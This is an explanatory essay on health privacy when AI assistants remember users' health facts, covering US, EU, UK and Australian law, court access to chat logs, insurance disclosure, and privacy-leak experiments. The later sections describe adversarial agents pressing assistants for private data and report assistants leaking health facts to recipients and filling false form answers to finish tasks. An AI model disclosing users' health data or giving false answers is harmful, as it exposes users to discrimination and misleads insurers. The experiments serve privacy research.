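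The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule may help Maya more directly. It covers companies outside HIPAA that offer a "personal health record", meaning an electronic record that can draw health information from several sources and that the person controls. After a breach, the company must tell the FTC, and must tell the people affected within 60 days of discovering it. The company's own unauthorised disclosure also counts as a breach, which is why the FTC could fine GoodRx under this rule, though it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception.

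ChatGPT with a user's hospital records and Apple Health connected looks a lot like a personal health record, which the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers. If it sent Maya's synced BRCA1 result to somebody without her authorisation, OpenAI might have to tell her. She can't complain about discrimination if she never learns that the result got out. It is less clear that the rule covers an ordinary chat history in which she once mentioned feeling sick, because the FTC wrote it for health records and health apps, while a general assistant has many other uses and may hold little health information.

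### Washington's law covers guesses

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, applies to companies that HIPAA does not cover. It protects information that a company can link to a person and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for example by machine learning. Under the Act, inferring such data counts as collecting it.

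The state's attorney general illustrates this with a retailer that gave shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they bought. The score is health data even though the shopping list is not. An assistant does much the same thing if it concludes from questions about soft cheese and hair dye that Maya is pregnant, and saves that conclusion.

A company may collect health data only with consent or as far as is necessary to provide what the consumer asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with a similar exception. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. To sell the data, a company needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. Consumers can have their data deleted, and the company must pass the request on to everyone it shared the data with.

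If Maya lived in Washington and her assistant mentioned her pregnancy in an email to her manager about travel dates, that might count as sharing without consent, because the assistant didn't need to mention it. But the legislature was thinking of advertisers and data brokers, and a court might be reluctant to treat a badly written email the same way. The Act also excludes people acting in an employment context, so Maya's position would be weaker if her employer had supplied the assistant.

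Unlike most US privacy laws, the Act lets individuals sue. They must show an injury to their business or property, such as a lost job, so embarrassment alone is not enough. Nevada has a similar law but does not allow private lawsuits. In Illinois, Representative Mary Beth Canty filed an amendment in May 2026 that would also count deriving health data as collecting it (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Utah limits advertising and the sale of personal information by chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist. Its law may not cover a general assistant that a user happens to tell about depression.

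### Two bills in Congress

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, would ban data brokers from selling or sharing people's health data, and ban anyone from providing it to a broker. Its definition of health data includes "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system" and covers inferred data as well as what people have said. Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the growing use of AI systems for private health matters made the bill more urgent.

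A company that violated the ban could have to pay up to 15% of its parent group's annual revenue, and individuals could sue. But the ban applies only when a broker is involved. The bill defines a broker as a business that provides, for payment or other value, data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. A provider collects Maya's data directly from her, so the bill doesn't appear to forbid it from selling her chats to a life insurer that keeps them to itself. The bill also wouldn't stop the provider from using her chats to choose its own advertisements.

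Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the House bill on 25 June 2026 and Warren introduced the Senate bill on 13 July. Both went to committees, and neither had become law by early December.

A broader proposal, the U.S. Congress' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026), has got further. It would extend rules like HIPAA's to the companies HIPAA doesn't cover. The Senate health committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 July, but it too had not become law by early December. Under the bill, people could see, correct and delete the health data a company held on them. The company would need written permission to sell the data or use it for marketing, and could not give it to a government agency without a warrant, subpoena or similar order. Individuals could not sue. The health department would have 18 months to write most of the rules.

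One clause of the bill would affect how assistants use memory, by applying HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard to AI. Under that standard, a hospital should generally use or disclose no more patient data than a purpose requires. The Senate HELP Committee's summary of the bill, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, describes a plan for guidance on applying the standard to AI. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, from the health data company Sahha, quotes the later text, which requires binding regulations and covers data used to "operate" a model as well as to train one. Under that wording, a regulator could ask why a model needs to read about Maya's pregnancy while it books a hotel. The committee also removed from the bill a requirement that health apps warn users, before collecting data such as step counts, that HIPAA would not protect it.

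### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds any company that handles personal data in the course of its business in the EU, whatever its industry. Article 9 puts health and genetic data among the "special categories", which a company may not process unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the obvious exception is explicit consent. This requires an express statement agreeing to the use, so a user who mentions an illness in passing has not clearly given it. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

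Consent works even less well for facts about relatives. Maya can agree to the processing of her own BRCA1 result, but she can't give explicit consent on behalf of her mother. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which covers Maya but not the company whose service she uses. A provider that stores "mother had breast cancer" therefore holds health data about a woman who may never have used the product.

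The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that special category data include data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact (case C-184/20). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the authorities would publish part of the declaration online, including his partner's name. Readers could deduce his sexual orientation from the name, so the Court held that publishing it was processing of special category data.

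By the same reasoning, an email saying that Maya "will then be away for several months" could contain health data even though it doesn't mention pregnancy. In 2024 the Court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), holding that customers' online orders for non-prescription medicines from a German pharmacy were health data even though a customer might be buying for somebody else. That reasoning covers Maya asking about nausea for her sister, at least when her questions make a condition reasonably likely.

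Special category data is hard to delimit because almost any long chat history would let a careful reader deduce something about the user's health. If all of that history counts, the category no longer separates sensitive data from other data. A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 reform package would have limited the category to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, but the Commission left that change out of the proposal it published in November 2025.

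It instead proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI systems. Companies would have to try to avoid collecting special category data, and remove any they found. Where removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The exception seems designed for data that enters training sets by accident. A memory feature that deliberately saves a user's diagnosis would have trouble qualifying.

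### Court orders for chat logs

Even if an assistant never reveals Maya's health facts in its messages, they could still reach outsiders because the company that runs it has a copy. Instructions to the model don't affect what a court can order the company to hand over.

TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, defence lawyers obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube for allegedly harming his mental health. The true number of cases is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public. Requests from governments and police are also growing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, though still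 a tiny fraction of its users.

People who sue over their health or their treatment at work are especially at risk of having their chats disclosed. If Maya lost her job and sued for pregnancy discrimination, her employer could ask for her chats about the pregnancy. A judge can limit such requests to what is relevant, but the employer may still read a lot about her nausea and her antidepressant.

Courts can also order a company to keep or hand over users' chats in cases that don't involve those users. In the copyright litigation brought by news publishers and authors, a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing a name doesn't always hide the person's identity, particularly when the chat mentions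 a rare disease and a home town.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops email companies from handing over the contents of messages in private lawsuits, but it isn't clear whether it protects chats with an assistant. On 3 December 2026, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the killer's ChatGPT logs. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports her finding that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, which is narrower than a ruling that it never applies. If other courts rule that the Act never applies to such chats, people in private lawsuits could more easily demand them directly from the provider.

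HIPAA would not have kept such material entirely out of court either. Hospitals must also obey court orders, and may answer a lawyer's subpoena under certain conditions, such as notice to the patient. Patients also have privilege, a right to keep some confidential conversations out of evidence. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations with licensed psychotherapists, reasoning that therapy depends on trust.

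No court has yet extended that privilege to an assistant, and the rulings on legal advice are not encouraging. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff concluded in *United States v. Heppner* that the defendant, who had prepared material with Claude, could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. The opinion, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company disclose data to third parties, including regulators. An article in Lawfare objects that lawyers store privileged files with cloud companies without losing the privilege, provided the company takes reasonable care. On that view, the wording of a privacy policy shouldn't decide whether the privilege is lost.

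A federal court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a woman representing herself had used AI tools to prepare her case. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one did not disclose her material to her opponent. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because *Gilbarco* was about work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit. A party generally loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or making it easy for an adversary to obtain, while attorney-client privilege is easier to lose. Neither doctrine would protect Maya's chat about morning sickness, because she did not write it for a lawsuit or a lawyer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that *Heppner* left open whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy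 would change the answer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with an AI should be privileged, as conversations with a therapist are. The Tumbler Ridge litigation suggests a reason for caution. Victims' families were suing OpenAI for negligence, and OpenAI wanted to seal the chat logs, which are evidence about its own conduct. A privilege meant for users would also protect the company unless it had an exception for such cases.

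### Advertising, staff and new terms

Even if the model never repeats a chat to anyone, the provider's advertising system can read it. Federal law does not generally forbid this if the company discloses it, but Washington's law and the GDPR would usually require the user's specific agreement. The advertisements can also reveal a health fact to other people. If Maya shares her screen in a meeting and an advertisement for maternity clothes appears beside her chat, her manager may realize she is pregnant.

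Employees and contractors may read chats too. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) describes a separate suit, in which OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented by accepting terms under which prompts may go to third parties. Many users will have accepted those terms without reading them. Washington's legislature rejected this kind of consent for health data, but most states have no such rule.

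The terms can also change after a user has shared information. The FTC holds that a company may not apply a weaker privacy policy to data it has already collected unless users actively agree. It enforced this in 2023 against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had rewritten its policy to allow wider sharing of data, including earlier customers' data. 1Health paid $75,000, which would not deter a large AI company, but it also had to accept limits on sharing. A change of owner raises a similar worry. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, many customers were alarmed that their data was up for sale, according to the news report that carried EPIC's warning about ChatGPT Health.

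Christakis proposes encryption strong enough to limit the provider's own access to health conversations. A company cannot give a court, an advertiser or a new owner text it cannot read. None of the five health products he compared offered such encryption.

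## What should an assistant tell an insurer?

When Maya applies for life insurance, her assistant can harm her by telling the insurer too much or too little. If it sends health facts that the application doesn't call for, she may pay more for her cover. If it leaves something out of an answer, the insurer may later refuse to pay her family. An omission can stay hidden for years, because insurers often check an application closely only after somebody claims.

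The law offers a fairly good way to avoid these mistakes. A consumer's duty to an insurer is now mostly to answer its questions truthfully, so the assistant can start from the wording of each question.

### What an applicant owes the insurer

The UK rules come from the *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012*. Before the Act took effect in April 2013, applicants had to volunteer any fact that mattered to the insurer, even if the insurer never asked. The Act abolished this duty, according to *Consumer Insurance Law* by the Law Commission, the public body that proposed the change.

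Consumers must now take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation. A court considers what a reasonable consumer would have done, taking into account how clear and specific the insurer's questions were and whether an agent was acting for the consumer. A dishonest answer always breaks the duty. An incomplete answer can break it too. *Consumer Insurance Act 2012* (2023), a guide by the law firm CMS, points out that a statement can be literally true and still be a misrepresentation. If an insurer asked Maya to list her medication and she listed only her hay fever tablets, her answer would be true but misleading.

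The consequences depend on how much she was at fault. After a deliberate or reckless misrepresentation, the insurer may cancel the policy from the start, refuse all claims and usually keep the premiums. After a careless one, the result depends on what the insurer would have done with a correct answer. If it would have refused Maya altogether, it may cancel the policy but must return her premiums. If it would have charged her more, it may pay only X% of a claim, where

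$$X = \frac{\text{premium actually charged}}{\text{premium the insurer would have charged}} \times 100$$

Suppose Maya pays £20 a month for £300,000 of cover, and a correct answer would have raised the price to £30. Her family would receive £200,000.

The insurer must prove that a correct answer would have changed its decision, as well as any claim that Maya was deliberate or reckless. But unless she shows otherwise, a court presumes she knew that a clear and specific question mattered to the insurer. Insurance Law Monthly's *Presentation of the risk* notes that relatively little case law exists on the Act, so it is hard to predict how judges would treat an application that software filled in.

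Australian consumers have had a similar duty since 2021. A life insurer there can cancel a policy over an innocent misrepresentation only within three years, and only if it would not have insured the person on any terms. There is no time limit for fraud. The 2026 ban on using genetic tests added an exception. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), people do not break their duty merely by failing to disclose protected genetic information, so an insurer cannot reduce or refuse a claim for that reason.

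Each US state has its own rules, and New York's are fairly typical. In *Vella v. Equitable Life* (1989), a federal appeals court applying New York law explained that applicants need not volunteer a fact unless a question plainly and directly calls for it. However, a false answer, even an honest mistake, lets the insurer cancel the policy if it would not have issued the same policy at the same price had it known the truth. An error that would reduce a British payout by a third could therefore cost an American family all of it. The insurer generally can't challenge the policy after two years. Some other states protect applicants who made honest mistakes, and some let insurers challenge fraud even after two years.

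### Silence, refusal and false answers

Consumers in all three places may lawfully stay silent about a fact the insurer has not asked for, and an assistant should usually do the same. Refusing to answer a question is also honest, but the insurer can then turn Maya down or ask for her permission to contact her doctor. Refusing only the awkward question may also suggest the answer. Applicants in Australia do not make a misrepresentation merely by leaving a question blank or giving an obviously incomplete answer.

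Many online forms will not let an applicant continue without choosing "yes" or "no". An assistant built to finish tasks might choose "no" to reach the next page, which would turn a refusal to answer into a lie. The assistant should instead stop at the question and tell Maya that the form requires an answer.

It should also stop without answering when it has no relevant information. If the insurer asks about heart disease and the assistant's memory contains nothing about Maya's heart, the assistant knows only that she never mentioned it. Answering "no" would be a guess, and Maya would suffer the consequences if it was wrong.

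Ignoring an insurer's email can also count as a misrepresentation. Under the UK Act, a consumer can make one by failing to comply with an insurer's request to confirm or correct details they gave earlier. Insurers often send a summary of the application for this purpose. If an assistant files the summary as routine post, a mistake that Maya would have noticed could go uncorrected.

### Does Maya know what her assistant remembers?

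An assistant may hold a health fact that its user has forgotten or never read. Agency law has a rule for human agents in this position, called imputation. Section 5.03 of the Restatement treats a principal as having notice of a fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties.

The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners hired roofers to buy and fit shingles. The packaging carried purchase terms, including an arbitration clause. The homeowners argued that they didn't know about the terms. The court held that the roofers' notice of the terms counted as the homeowners' own, because the roofers had opened the packages while doing the job.

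DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an art collector who uses an agent to buy property for a museum. The agent learns that someone else has an unrecorded claim to it and doesn't tell her. The law treats the collector as if she had known, so she takes the property subject to that claim. DeMott, a Duke law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, argues that this rule deals with agents' temptation to keep quiet about facts their principal would rather not hear. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020), part of a collection of international commercial law principles, states a similar rule that covers facts the agent ought to have known.

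Suppose Maya once uploaded a long clinic letter to ask about a phrase on the first page. The third page mentions a heart murmur. She never read that part, but the assistant saved it. When the insurer asks about heart problems, she answers no. If a human secretary had read the letter and filled in the form for her, a court could well treat Maya as knowing about the murmur.

No court appears to have decided whether a fact held only in an AI assistant's memory counts as known to the applicant. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic AI* (2026), a set of slides for a legal training course, describes much of the law on AI agents as unsettled, including which legal framework applies.

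The strongest argument against counting the saved letter as something Maya knew is that the law has so far treated software as a tool, not an agent. On this view, the letter is more like one in her desk drawer, and the court would ask whether she was careless not to read it. Charging Maya with knowing everything in her assistant's memory may also be unfair, because she would be answering for what a company had designed its software to save or infer. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law cannot properly account for developers, who keep influencing an assistant while it acts for its user.

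But someone who lets an assistant read her records and complete a form benefits from its knowledge. An insurer could object that she should not be able to use the assistant to find every helpful detail and then disclaim knowledge of the unhelpful ones. A British court might reach a similar result without imputing the assistant's knowledge to her, by deciding that a reasonable consumer with such a tool would have checked her records first. That standard seems demanding today but may seem less so once most applicants use assistants.

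The question matters for unread documents, connected medical records and guesses. It does not arise for Maya's four facts, because she told the assistant all of them. If the assistant has a record that conflicts with an answer Maya is about to give, it should tell her before she submits the form, unless the record reveals something she has chosen not to learn, such as a genetic risk. That exception is another reason to ask users in advance what they want to hear. The assistant should not correct the answer with the insurer without her knowledge.

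The law is clearer when the assistant itself gives a false answer, because Maya would be responsible under most legal approaches. DeMott explains that under agency law, a principal is generally responsible for statements an agent makes as part of the job, even if she authorised only true ones. The UK Act leaves such rules in place. If the law instead treats the assistant as a tool, the false answer counts as Maya's own. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a California statute under which an AI system's autonomy does not break the chain of accountability. The statute concerns lawsuits over harm, not insurance applications, but it suggests that blaming the assistant would be a weak excuse. Maya might be able to recover her loss from the provider, though that would require a separate and uncertain claim.

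### Maya's application, fact by fact

Before the assistant puts a health fact into the application, it needs answers to four questions:

- Did the insurer ask for it?
- May the insurer lawfully ask for it and use it?
- Is the fact established, or did the assistant only infer it?
- Has Maya approved the answer?

If the insurer didn't ask about a health fact, the assistant should leave it out. If the insurer asked but had no right to, the assistant should also leave it out and tell Maya why. It should refer all other questions to her, including a draft answer only when it has reliable information rather than a guess.

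In most US states a life insurer may ask for Maya's BRCA1 result and use it. If the form asks whether she has had a genetic test, the assistant should draft a truthful answer from the clinic's report and show it to her. She can then approve it, refuse to answer, or look for an insurer that doesn't ask. If the form asks only whether she has had cancer, the true answer is no, and the assistant should not add the variant. A question about "any abnormal test result" is harder, because a BRCA1 variant probably counts as one. The assistant should tell Maya this, so that she can decide how to answer or ask the insurer what the question means.

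In Australia, the assistant should leave out Maya's genetic test result even if a broad question would cover it. It still shouldn't write "no" if the insurer asks whether she has had a genetic test, because the Australian exception protects people who do not disclose, and it is unclear whether it would protect a false statement. Maya can leave the answer blank or write that the law does not require the information. The protection is worth having, as a case described by PPS Mutual (2026), an Australian insurer, shows. Before the ban, a woman with a BRCA variant faced higher premiums and exclusions from cancer cover even after preventive surgery.

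**Her mother's breast cancer.** Life insurers in Australia and the United States are allowed to ask about illness in the family, and many do. They often want to know how old the relative was at diagnosis, which the assistant's note does not record. The assistant should ask Maya for the age and not estimate it from her mother's date of birth. In Australia, it should name the disease and leave out any genetic test her mother had. In most American states, insurers may ask about that test too, but the assistant should not mention it when asked only about illness.

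Both insurers may ask about Maya's depression, and she will probably have to give the diagnosis, dates and treatment. She told the assistant that her medication is for depression, so it can draft that part. If it had only the drug's name in memory, it should not supply the diagnosis, because doctors also prescribe antidepressants for anxiety and some kinds of pain. It also should not call her depression "mild" to help her. Her answer may affect what the policy covers as well as its price. Libatique (2026) writes in *Life insurers allowed to limit, not drop, mental health cover* that a final report on the Australian industry's code would let insurers limit mental health cover but not remove it completely.

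Insurers in both countries may generally ask about pregnancy, because it is not genetic information. The note that Maya is ten weeks pregnant goes out of date within days. If she applies a month later, the assistant should not add four weeks and write "fourteen", since she may have had a miscarriage and not mentioned it. It can show her the question and ask how she wants to answer. The same neutral wording works if the assistant has only guessed that she is pregnant from her questions about cheese and hair dye, because it keeps the guess off a legal document and avoids confronting her with it.

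The table shows what the assistant should do when a life insurer asks directly about each fact. If the insurer does not ask, the assistant should leave out all four facts.

| Fact | Most US states | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 result | Draft a truthful answer for Maya to approve | Leave it out and tell Maya |
| Mother's breast cancer | Draft an answer and ask for missing details | Same, without any genetic test |
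| Depression | Draft an answer and ask for missing details | Same |
| Pregnancy | Show Maya the question | Show Maya the question |

Approval is only useful if Maya reads what she approves. If the approval button came at the end of a 40-page application, she would probably click it without reading. The assistant could instead fill in her address and bank details itself, then list the health questions with each proposed answer and its source, such as "from your message in March". Checking the list would take her a few minutes, and few people buy life insurance often enough for that to be a serious burden.

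### When the assistant works for the insurer

Insurers also use assistants to sell policies and answer customers' questions. Suppose Maya asks a US health insurer's chatbot whether a plan covers a certain maternity clinic. She adds that she is ten weeks pregnant and nervous about her health because her mother had breast cancer.

The chatbot needs only the plan and the clinic. It can respond kindly to her worries without asking whether cancer runs in the family or whether she has had a test. Its record could read "asked whether the plan covers this clinic", which is enough for a colleague who takes over the chat. Neither her family history nor whether she has had a test should reach the people or software that set prices, because the insurer may not lawfully use either for pricing.

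A life insurer in most US states has more freedom, since it may ask about all of this in an application. A sales chat is still a bad place to collect it, because Maya may not realise that a casual remark could affect her price, and she might be asking for her sister. It is better for the insurer to ask health questions in the application, where the wording is fixed and she can check her answers.

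In Australia, an insurer could commit an offence if its chatbot encourages or rewards people for providing genetic information, because both count as soliciting it. Regulation Tomorrow says that an insurer can be liable even if it outsources underwriting or also wanted the information for other purposes. Buying the chatbot from a software supplier would therefore not protect it. If Maya mentions her BRCA1 result unprompted, the safest design removes it before the transcript reaches any system that assesses applicants.

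Keeping chats away from underwriters can hurt customers too. Imagine that Maya tells a life insurer's chatbot about her depression, thinks the insurer now knows, and skips the question on the form. When her family claims, the insurer replies that no underwriter saw the chat. Her family could argue that imputation applies to companies as well as consumers, so the insurer should be treated as knowing what she told the chatbot. Under the UK Act, an agent counts as the insurer's agent when the insurer has expressly authorised it to collect information from the consumer. But it is just as uncertain here whether a chatbot can be an agent. The chatbot can prevent much of this trouble by telling Maya at the time that it will not pass the information on and that she still has to answer the question on the form.

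The UK Act also has a test for whether an intermediary that seems to serve both sides works for the insurer or the consumer. This test may become important if providers start selling insurance through their assistants. Placing a type of policy with only one insurer suggests that the intermediary works for that insurer. Charging the consumer a fee or promising impartial advice suggests that it works for the consumer. Maya pays for her assistant and might assume it works for her, but its provider earns a commission from the insurer the assistant recommends.

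### Two experiments with persistent questions

The rules above assume that an insurer asks a fixed list of questions. When two AI agents deal with each other, one can keep asking, and each request can sound reasonable. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested how assistants handle such requests when buying travel, property and insurance services.

They invented 12 users, four for each of the three fields, and gave each one emails, a calendar, financial documents and a medical history. An assistant had to arrange something for the user, such as a package of health, home and travel insurance, by talking to a provider's agent. That agent offered real options but also tried to obtain private details, giving plausible reasons. Some of the 611 attempts were for information unrelated to the task. Others were for information that was related but unnecessary, or that the assistant should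 have shared only in a general form. A language model compared the assistant's messages with the private text and counted a leak when that text appeared.

The table covers all three fields. The last column shows how much of the requested plan the assistant completed.

| Model | Attempts that produced a leak | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 96% |
| o3-mini | 60% | 74% |
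| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 83% |

The models that finished more of the task also tended to leak more, although o3-mini leaked more than Gemini 2.5 Flash and completed less. Gomaa and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 leaked health information in 96% of insurance attempts, apparently 51 out of 53, and financial information in 66%. When the same model was arranging a property purchase, it leaked health information in 50% of attempts, though the margin of error is plus or minus 28 points. The model probably shares health facts more often in a conversation about insurance because they seem more relevant there.

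The 96% includes answers that were too detailed as well as facts the assistant should have withheld altogether. A health insurer may need to know that a customer wants maternity cover, but not the name of her midwife. In insurance, leaks were most common (94%) where the assistant should have given a general version of the information. Even information unrelated to the task leaked in 58% of attempts. In the conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the assistants never checked whether the requirements cited by the provider's agent were real.

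These figures describe 2025 models facing an agent that was trying to extract data, and none of the tasks was a life insurance application, so they don't show how often an assistant would tell an honest insurer too much. The assistants had no reliable source to check the agent's claims against and no user to ask. Gomaa and colleagues leave human approval for future work, so the experiment shows what can happen when the assistant skips Maya's approval, but not how well her approval would protect her.

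*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) uses an audit called Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage (CMPL), in which an insurer's agent questions a hospital's agent. The hospital's agent had to help verify an insurance claim using an invented patient's record. It was allowed to share the patient's identity, policy details, latest visit, billing information and current conditions. Its instructions ruled out everything else, including illness in the family, and told it to put privacy before helpfulness.

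The insurer's agent tried to learn one forbidden fact in up to 100 exchanges. One version made a multi-step plan and followed it, while another chose a new approach after every reply. Both versions ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model. The tests covered 20 patients.

The hospital's agent revealed family history for 13 of the 20 patients (65%) when the questioner followed a plan, and for 15 (75%) when it adapted after each reply. An older attack that made separate attempts without remembering the conversation succeeded for only 15% of patients. The planning questioner's rate rose to 90% with a larger model and fell to 55% with a smaller one. In ordinary runs, where the insurer's agent was only trying to settle the claim, the hospital's agent revealed no family history.

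In a separate test, Das and colleagues counted a leak if the questioner correctly inferred the patient's mental health condition with high confidence, even if the hospital's agent never named it. That happened for 70% of patients with the planning version and 60% with the adaptive one. In one case the hospital's agent mentioned sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. The questioner also guessed a condition for every patient who had none. A real insurer that acted on such guesses would penalise people for illnesses they didn't have.

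Some of the mental health disclosures may have been within the rules, because the sample record that guided the creation of the patients lists an anxiety disorder among the current conditions, which the agent was allowed to share. The family history result does not have this problem, but with only 20 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, compared with the measured 75%. All the answers came from one fairly small model, so newer assistants may do better. The test also does not cover the law, and a US health insurer that kept asking about family illness might itself be breaking GINA.

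The ordinary claims took two to five exchanges. Successful attacks often took ten to twenty, and the questioner usually put off finishing the claim to keep the conversation going. A limit on the number of exchanges might therefore stop many leaks with little inconvenience to honest insurers, though Das and colleagues did not test one. Maya's assistant could similarly limit the exchange by asking the life insurer to send all its questions in writing and sending back only the answers she has approved.

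## How often do assistants state health facts to the wrong people?

In the insurance experiments, an outsider kept pressing the assistant for private facts. Maya's hotel and her manager are unlikely to do that. If they learn from her assistant that she is pregnant, the assistant probably volunteered the fact while doing something else. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving assistants ordinary errands for invented people and checking what the assistants write.

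### How a test for direct leaks works

The researchers invent a user and write down facts about that person as an assistant would store them. They set a task that ends in a message to a particular recipient. For each task, someone labels each fact in advance as one the message needs or one it should leave out. The same fact can get different labels, as two tasks for Maya show.

| Fact in memory | Tell her manager when she can travel | Register with a midwife |
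|---|---|---|
| Free from 3 to 7 March | Needed | No label |
| Ten weeks pregnant | Leave out | Needed |
| Takes an antidepressant | Leave out | Needed |
| Mother had breast cancer | Leave out | No label |

"No label" means that reasonable people might disagree, so the fact doesn't count either way. The assistant gets the memories and the task and writes the message. A judge, usually a second language model, then lists the facts in it. Any listed fact that should have stayed out is a direct leak.

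Good tests count both leaks and how many of the needed facts reached the recipient. Counting only leaks would favour useless assistants, such as one that sent Maya's midwife a blank page.

Two earlier sets of tests, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, established this approach with short scenes built around a secret. In ConfAIde's scenes with several people, GPT-3.5 revealed the secret 95% of the time and GPT-4 did so 22% of the time, according to *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025).

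### CIMemories: 147 facts per user

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave each of ten invented users an average of 147 facts instead of one secret. A language model made up the facts from three life events per user, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity, and spread them over nine subjects, including health and mental health. Each user had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease.

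Labelling every pair by hand would have taken nearly 7,000 decisions per user, so the researchers used GPT-5. It played three kinds of people from a well-known series of privacy surveys: one who distrusts organisations that ask for personal information, one who weighs privacy against benefits, and one who is mostly unconcerned. GPT-5 labelled each pair ten times in each role, and the researchers kept a label only when all the answers agreed. The average task had about 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 without a label.

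The test therefore covers fairly clear cases. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, counted only messages that explicitly stated the whole fact, so a hint that Maya would "be away for several months" would not have counted. But the prompt encouraged sharing by telling the models to take the memories into account and write a "complete message".

Each model wrote five messages for every task. The table shows how many of the facts leaked at least once, and how many of the needed facts an average message contained.

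| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Over roughly 230 messages per user, 69% of the user's private facts appeared at least once in a Qwen-3 message where they did not belong. This figure is cumulative, not the share of facts disclosed in each message.

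GPT-4o leaked the least but also shared the fewest needed facts, so it leaked less partly because it said less. GPT-5 shared almost as many needed facts as Qwen-3 while leaking far fewer, so an assistant can be useful without leaking as much as Qwen-3 did.

In many of the errors, the assistant chose a relevant subject but shared details the recipient didn't need. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14% of those the office didn't need. An assistant could make the same mistake with health. If Maya asked it to book a pregnancy exercise class, it might correctly decide that health was relevant and then mention her antidepressant.

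Other leaked health facts were irrelevant to the message. In one message, the assistant told a financial aid office about an increased dose of blood pressure medication. In another, it told a bank's loan officer that the applicant's weight had fallen from 102 to 85 kilograms. Mireshghallah and colleagues break down GPT-5's results by subject only for a few example tasks, so they give no overall rate for health.

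### Why leaks add up

GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each prompt five times raised the figure to 25.1%.

Much of this growth is arithmetic. If a fact has a probability $p$ of wrongly appearing in any one message, the probability that it has appeared at least once after $m$ messages is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, this comes to 18% after 40 messages and 63% after 200. The total can only rise, because nobody can take back a fact once a recipient has read it.

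Repeating a prompt adds leaks because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a discreet message one time and an indiscreet one the next. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, and each run independent of the others, five runs would have raised the share of facts leaked from 9.6% to about 40%. It rose only to 25.1%, which suggests that some facts leaked repeatedly while others were at little risk.

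The 9.6% figure is more relevant for someone like Maya, who would use an assistant for many different errands. It amounts to about 14 of 147 facts over 40 messages, spread among many recipients.

The risk also grows with the size of the memory. In a version with five users, the researchers kept the needed facts the same and gradually added facts the model should withhold. GPT-5 leaked steadily more and became no more useful. Real memories may be smaller than the invented ones, at least for now. In the study by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT users who had any saved entries had about 30 each.

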